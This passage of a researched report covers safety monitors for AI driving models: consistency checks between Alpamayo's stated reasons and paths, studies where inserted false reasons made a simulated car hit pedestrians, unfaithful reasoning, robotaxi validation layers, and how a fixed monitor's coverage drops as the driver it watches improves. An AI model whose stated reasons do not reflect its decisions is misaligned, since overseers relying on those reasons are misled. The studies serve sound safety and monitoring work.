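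Even the best version, which used Opus, raised many false alarms when used as a safety monitor. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle, which looks for unusual camera images, caught at most three of the unsafe paths. A rule that warned when another road user could be reached within two seconds caught four but raised 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues describe these two monitors as simple reference points, because AlpaSim does not provide some of the information that stronger monitors need.

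To test more unsafe paths, the researchers searched 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and found 15 in which a reliable reason came with an unsafe path. Ten of these paths did not match their reasons. Depending on the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15 and the raw-waypoint monitor flagged 7 to 9, so the advantage of lane measurements was not clear in these cases.

### Running the check while the car drives

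Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Of the judges that the researchers timed, only Jev came close to this speed, and it had the lowest F1 of the four. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds with lane measurements, and a car at 20 m/s travels 75 metres in that time. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since each one covers 6.4 seconds and overlaps with the next, but a judge this slow would still miss sudden dangers.

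On 92 pairs with enough earlier plans, requiring two warnings in a row raised the precision of the lane-aware monitor with Qwen from 58% to 88% but cut its recall from 88% to 60%. Lowering the warning threshold to a rating of 1 had a similar effect. The four judges then had precision between 77% and 88% but caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest using the strict setting when a warning triggers a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, while a looser one could pick out plans for engineers to review later.

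The monitors only rated recorded plans, so the study does not show whether acting on their warnings would prevent crashes. Intervening can also cause harm. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested another driving model with a monitor meant to step in when the car's direction conflicted with its instructions. The monitor never detected such a conflict, but its limits on the car's controls cut short evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score.

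NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes Alpamayo as a data-centre model that developers can use to train smaller models for vehicles. Alpamayo itself would not run in the car, so a monitor there could check reasons against the planned path only if the smaller model also wrote reasons.

### Whether the reason influences the path

A reason can match a path without having influenced it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Suppose a model's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree. If the reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is removed from the image. Alpamayo's design does not guarantee faithfulness, because the network that generates the path can use the camera images directly as well as the written reason.

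The most direct test is to replace the reason and leave the images unchanged. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, inserting a reason to brake for a car reduced the distance travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres. They then put an obstacle on the road and inserted the claim that the road was clear as a reason to accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it always stopped when it used its own reasons. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false reason had no effect.

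These results show that the stated reason can change the planned path, but they may exaggerate the effect. Alpamayo was trained mainly on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect it to rely more on text when it sees unfamiliar simulated ones. The effect was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. They think this is because Alpamayo-R1 lacks the later training that strengthens the link between reasons and actions.

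Another model in the study, ORION, shows why agreement between a model's stated reasons and its actions is poor evidence that the reasons influence the actions. ORION's reasons agreed with its actions more consistently than Alpamayo's did, but inserted text affected its path regardless of what the text meant. When the researchers inserted a reason that had previously led to braking, shuffling its words made almost no difference to the effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" slowed the car about twice as much as the original sentence.

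Other studies found a looser connection in Alpamayo:

- Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The path often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse.
- Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, examined 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1. When the reason was to stop, the path did not do so in 38% of cases. But they counted a stop only if the car's speed fell below 0.5 m/s by the end of the path. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it would fail this test even if it were slowing correctly for a distant light. When they blurred and partly covered the front camera images, the path changed but the reason stayed the same in 14% of cases.
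- Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added noise, fog or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's reason changed, its path changed 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. They note that this is only a correlation, since a degraded image could affect both outputs separately.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a change in the model's stated reason could warn of a large change in its planned path. This signal caught 65% of large path changes, with a false positive rate of 10%. The test compares each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car on the road does not have. They suggest comparing reasons from consecutive frames instead, but random variation could make this difficult. Mayumu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed altered the reason in 88 of 100 scenes.

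These findings are compatible. Replacing the stated reason can push the path in a particular direction, while the other studies show that the path also changes because of factors that the text leaves out. A mismatch between the reason and the path is useful even when the reason has no influence on the path, because it shows that two outputs based on the same scene disagree. If the reason strongly influences the path, the consistency check can become less useful. In the pedestrian experiment, the false reason and the accelerating path agreed, so a consistency monitor would have raised no alarm, and only a check on the reason itself could have caught the error.

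Foutter and colleagues used consistency checks to train a driving model rather than to monitor it. They trained a small network called Pinocchio on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro to detect mismatches between the scene, the stated reason and the planned path, then rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. Fully consistent outputs rose to 61%, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths, while the average path error increased from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. In 66 scenes with artificially added hazards, the model responded correctly in both words and path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons can be fully consistent with its path even if it computed the path in some other way.

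### Explanations written after a failure

Writing a reason before every movement takes time, so the small driving model in *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) leaves language out of real-time control. One part plans the path from camera images in 34 milliseconds. A separate part can describe the scene and the intended manoeuvre, but running both takes 196 milliseconds. The car therefore drives without the language part and records its camera images. After a failure, engineers run the language part on the images recorded just before the failure.

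In one simulated example, the car ran a red light. According to comments generated after the drive, it first stopped for the light, then went ahead with its turn after the light had turned red again. These comments can help engineers work out what happened, but they cannot trigger a warning because they don't exist while the car is driving.

The comments also cannot be the reasons for the car's decisions, since the language part had no role in making those decisions. Huang and colleagues had another language model compare the comments with reference descriptions, and RT-VLA scored 50.9, close to the 51.8 of the much larger model it learned from. The score measures how well the comments describe driving scenes, not whether they identify the cause of a failure.

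## Independent safety checks in robotaxis and production cars

Some cars on public roads run a separate safety check alongside their main driving model. Waymo and Zoox have described such checks in their driverless robotaxis, and NVIDIA has described one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which a driver must supervise. The companies explain how the checks fit into the car but publish almost nothing about how well they work. Any such figures would also go out of date as the driving model changed, because a check's value depends on the mistakes that model makes.

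### Waymo's validation layer

The main model in a Waymo car generates trajectories, which specify where the car should be at each moment. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a separate onboard layer that verifies these trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

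Some of these checks could be simple formulas. A car taking a bend with a 40-metre radius at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r = 400/40 = 10$ m/s², more than most tyres can provide even on a dry road. Checking for a collision is harder because it requires forecasting what other road users will do. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, so at least part of it is learned, but it has not disclosed which checks use neural networks and which use fixed rules.

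If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not explain what the car does next. It might follow another trajectory, brake or pull over. A false alarm would do much less harm if the car switched trajectories than if it braked or pulled over.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to Waymo, the main model produces lists of objects and road features that make validation possible, as well as "signals for trajectory validation". The layer therefore seems to rely partly on information from the model it checks. If the model misses a cyclist, a check that uses only the model's list of objects will approve a path through the cyclist. Waymo does not say whether the layer also has its own perception.

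Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver and, in the 2025 post, over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These results are for the whole car, so they don't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo has not published the labels used to train the layer, how often the layer rejects a safe trajectory, or how often it has intervened.

### Zoox's collision checking

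Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. It published its safety framework in August 2026, as it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. The main driving software locates the car, detects other road users and predicts their movements, plans a trajectory and controls the car. A separate layer then checks the planned trajectory for collisions. Zoox states that this layer uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether to intervene, so it could detect a cyclist that the main software missed.

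Zoox's *Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advertisement from 2024 or earlier, describes the company's Collision Avoidance System, which processes raw sensor data with a mixture of deep learning and interpretable geometric algorithms. The system looks for imminent collisions with obstacles along the car's intended path. This is a narrower task than Waymo's, which includes traffic laws.

*Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a Zoox patent application, proposes a secondary system that can take control to avoid a collision. According to the abstract, the main system sends the secondary system a preferred trajectory and a contingency, such as slowing down. The secondary system checks each for possible collisions, for consistency with the car's position and heading, and for manoeuvres the car cannot perform. If the preferred trajectory fails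 these checks, the car can follow the contingency instead. This resembles the Simplex design, except that the main system supplies the contingency. Zoox considered this design, but the application does not show that its robotaxis use it.

Zoox's framework does not include false alarm rates, intervention counts or training labels for the collision checker. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that Zoox also withholds its numerical safety target and the level its fleet has reached. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* says the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

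Three weeks before publishing the framework, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene. The Next Web does not report what the collision checker did. A checker that looks only for collisions could miss this kind of danger, because driving into a fire scene is dangerous even if the car hits nothing. If the checker and the main driving system use the same cameras and lidar, smoke can also degrade the data for both, even though separate software interprets it.

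### NVIDIA's two driving systems

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses two sets of driving software from NVIDIA. An end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data into a driving plan, does most of the driving. A more traditional system, which NVIDIA calls the classical safety stack, runs in parallel. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the pairing provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

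In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails for AI driving models as deterministic, rule-based functions, which always produce the same result from the same input. They include automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot monitoring. Fixed rules can still depend on learned perception. NVIDIA lists "world model perception" among these functions but does not say how much of it consists of neural networks.

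NVIDIA's product page places Alpamayo, the model whose stated reasons Yu and colleagues compared with its paths, on the end-to-end side. During a test drive that Hawkins describes, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained why the company keeps the classical system: "we don't know what it can't do". Hawkins explains in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* that engineers can verify parts of the classical system more easily because it follows established rules and processes. Huang called the combination unique, but Hawkins notes that other companies also pair end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules.

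Public accounts differ on how the car chooses between the two systems. TechInformed (2026) quotes Huang as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes the two systems running in parallel and the car picking between them. If the end-to-end model is confident but wrong, an evaluator that relies on the model's confidence would leave it in control, while one that compares the safety of both proposed paths might reject its plan. NVIDIA has not published what inputs the evaluator uses or whether it is learned.

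The human driver is a further safeguard. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, classifies the system as Level 2, so the driver must stay attentive and be ready to take over at any moment. Mercedes planned to offer it in California in late 2026, and Mercedes-Benz gives the first half of 2027 for the wider United States and Germany. The system is already on sale in China, but 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?* reports that NVIDIA's work on Mercedes's driving software excludes the Chinese market, so experience there is not evidence about NVIDIA's pairing.

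The available results don't measure the classical system separately either. The CLA earned the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety assessor, but that score covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, not how often one system corrects the other. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers took over about as often as they did in Tesla's system, but that comparison counts interventions by people. In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, La Rocco describes a test ride on which the car turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it, but does not report whether the classical system reacted. NVIDIA has not published how often the classical system overrides the end-to-end model or how many of those overrides are unnecessary.

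### Checks on commercial robots

Comparable disclosures from makers of commercial robots are hard to find. The closest example is in NVIDIA's description of its safety platform for robots. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the platform's hardware and software in its own system for detecting nearby people. SAFE instead predicts whether a robot will fail at its task. NVIDIA gives no error rates for Agility's system.

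The platform also includes a reference design for warehouses, in which learned perception software uses fixed cameras to track people and forklifts. In one example, a forklift loading a trailer keeps slowing or stopping because its own safety sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, a separate program switches off the forklift's safety functions. It switches them back on when a worker enters the area. A monitor also restores them if it detects blocked cameras, dim lighting or other unfamiliar conditions.

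This arrangement uses learned software to relax a restriction, unlike a collision checker in a car. If the software missed a worker, that worker would have less protection than without the cameras. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has examined the safety concept, but NVIDIA does not report how often the cameras miss people.

### One monitor and five versions of a driver

If companies published how many crashes their checks prevent, the figures would apply only to the driving software used in the measurements. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how an unchanged monitor performs as the driving software it watches keeps learning.

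The driver was an end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. The monitor had no learned parts. It compared two consecutive lidar scans to find obstacles and estimate how fast the car was approaching them, then triggered emergency braking if the car was getting too close to stop. The researchers saved the driver at five stages of training, C1 to C5. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips, covering every combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

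They tested the monitor by replaying the trips:

1. The driver makes the trip without the monitor, and the simulator records the starting conditions and every action. The trip ends when the car crashes or reaches its destination.
2. The simulator repeats the same actions with the monitor running but disconnected from the brakes. Any alert during this part counts as a false alarm.
3. If the original trip ended in a crash, the monitor gains control of the brakes two seconds before the collision. If the car then avoids it, the intervention counts as successful.

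Repeating the trip with the monitor connected throughout could give misleading results, because an early false alarm might slow the car enough for a pedestrian to finish crossing before it arrives. The monitor would then appear to have prevented a crash without ever detecting the pedestrian. The replay removes this kind of luck, but it also leaves out the harm that false alarms can do, such as causing a car behind to hit the braking vehicle, so the monitor cannot cause a crash in this experiment.

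The car travels 28 metres in two seconds at its top speed of 50 km/h. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 19 metres to stop, so the monitor has about 0.6 seconds to react to a stationary obstacle. A correct warning three seconds before the crash would count as a false alarm, much like the early warning in the EvoEye example.

The main measure is coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{crashes prevented by the monitor}}{\text{crashes without the monitor}}.$$

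The crash rate of the car with the monitor is the driver's own crash rate multiplied by 1 minus the monitor's coverage. In the lightest traffic, C1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre on its own and the monitor's coverage was 76%, so the car with the monitor crashed $0.95 \times 0.24 = 0.228$ times per kilometre. The table shows crashes per kilometre in the lightest traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

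| Driver | Alone, light traffic | Coverage | With monitor | Alone, double vehicles | Coverage | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

C5 was the safest driver on its own, but the monitor prevented the smallest share of its crashes. With twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. With the monitor, C5 was less safe than C2 at all four traffic levels, although the difference was only 4% in the lightest traffic. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

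With the monitor, C5 was safer than C1, C3 or C4, so more training did not always make the complete car less safe. The car became less safe when C5 replaced C2, because C2 happened to make mistakes that the monitor could handle well.

Even this monitor raised false alarms so often that a real car braking hard at each one would be unusable. In the lightest traffic, it raised them in 0.5% to 0.8% of simulation steps, or about once every 13 to 20 seconds.

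### How a better driver can cause more crashes

Suppose the original driver creates 100 hazards over some distance and the monitor has 90% coverage, which leaves 10 crashes. If an improved driver creates only 40 hazards over the same distance but coverage falls to 70%, 12 crashes remain.

Coverage can fall this way even if the monitor becomes no worse at handling any particular kind of hazard. If the driver creates $h_i$ hazards of type $i$ and the monitor prevents a share $c_i$ of them, the number of crashes is

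$$\sum_i h_i(1-c_i).$$

Suppose the monitor prevents every crash into a stopped vehicle but none with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The original driver's 100 hazards consist of 90 stopped vehicles and 10 pedestrians. The improved driver's 40 consist of 28 stopped vehicles and 12 pedestrians. Crashes rise from 10 to 12 because the monitor was already preventing the crashes into stopped vehicles, and the improved driver has two more pedestrian hazards.

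If the improved driver had instead created 28 hazards with stopped vehicles and 8 with pedestrians, coverage would still have fallen, to 78%, but the car would have crashed only 8 times. Lower coverage therefore doesn't always mean a less safe car. If the monitor's success rate for each type of hazard stays the same, the car becomes less safe only if the driver creates more hazards of a type that the monitor often misses. Terrosi and colleagues don't break down the crashes by type, so their results don't show which hazards C5 created more often than C2.

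Their simulated car was also extremely unsafe, with even C5 crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic without the monitor, and all five versions came from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is in real cars. They argue that this proof is enough to rule out safety cases that simply assume the effect will not happen.

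In the experiment, such an assumption makes the estimated crash rate 39% too low. Combining C5's hazard rate with C2's coverage gives an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, when the actual rate was 0.174. The assumption is still tempting because it saves a great deal of testing. In another invented example, if a driver creates one hazard every 10,000 km and the monitor misses one in 100, the car should crash once every million kilometres. Engineers could estimate each number separately with much less driving than they would need to observe the crashes. After an update, they would need to measure only the new driver's hazard rate.

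### Retesting after an update

The problem can be worse for a learned monitor. The lidar monitor applied the same rules to every version of the driver, while FusionMonitor learned from the crashes of one version of Apollo. If an update teaches Apollo to brake earlier for stopped lorries, the monitor may keep warning near lorries because the old version crashed there. It may also miss a new kind of error that never appeared in its training data. Both its recall and its false positive rate can get worse.

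Retraining a network can also change what its internal features represent, so a monitor that uses those features, such as SAFE, may misread them even when the robot's behaviour has barely changed. Engineers would have to recalibrate any conformal threshold too. A checker with its own perception, like Zoox's, does not depend on the network's internal features, but its coverage still depends on which hazards the driver creates.

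Terrosi and colleagues ask whether the monitor's coverage would fall further if the driver learned from its alerts. Such training would strongly reward the driver for avoiding the hazards that the monitor detects, but not for avoiding those it misses. Waymo's driving model learns partly from feedback by the Critic, a learned system that looks for poor driving in recordings and simulations. The Critic is separate from the onboard validation layer, but Waymo builds the Critic and the driving model from the same underlying model. If the Critic and the validation layer miss the same mistakes, training could leave those mistakes in the driving model. Waymo has not published enough about the layer to show whether this happens.

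Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the driver and monitor together every time the learned driver changes. For a learned monitor, this means several measurements on the new version:

- **The driver alone.** Running it without the monitor shows how often it now creates each kind of hazard.
- **The monitor's coverage.** Replaying those runs shows which of the new crashes the monitor prevents. If it misses many, engineers can retrain it on them and test it again on separate runs.
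- **The complete car.** The monitor must be free to act at any time, so that the test includes harm from false alarms. Engineers should compare the result with that of the previous driver and monitor together, since comparing the drivers alone would have favoured C5 over C2.

The tests require more driving as the driver improves. At C5's crash rate in light traffic, engineers would see 100 crashes without the monitor in about 345 km. If a driver crashed once every 100,000 km, they would need 10 million km. Even then, a monitor that prevented 90 of the 100 crashes could have a true coverage between about 82% and 95%, so the share of crashes it misses would be uncertain by more than a factor of three.

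Developers can find hazards faster by searching for them in simulation, but the search changes the mix of hazards. In the invented example, coverage is 90% with the original driver's own mix but would be 50% on a test set with equal numbers of stopped vehicles and pedestrians. Zoox corrects for this kind of difference by weighting its simulation results by how often its fleet meets each situation. It also replays recorded drives through its latest software. Waymo warns, however, that the other vehicles in a simple replay don't react to what the car does, so it favours simulations in which they do.

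The companies' release procedures partly address the need for retesting. Zoox updates its estimate of the complete system's risk before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. Waymo releases a retrained driver only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework, and NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a framework for testing driving systems in simulation. None of the three has published its check's coverage before and after an update. Those figures would show whether the mistakes a better driver still makes are harder for the check to catch.
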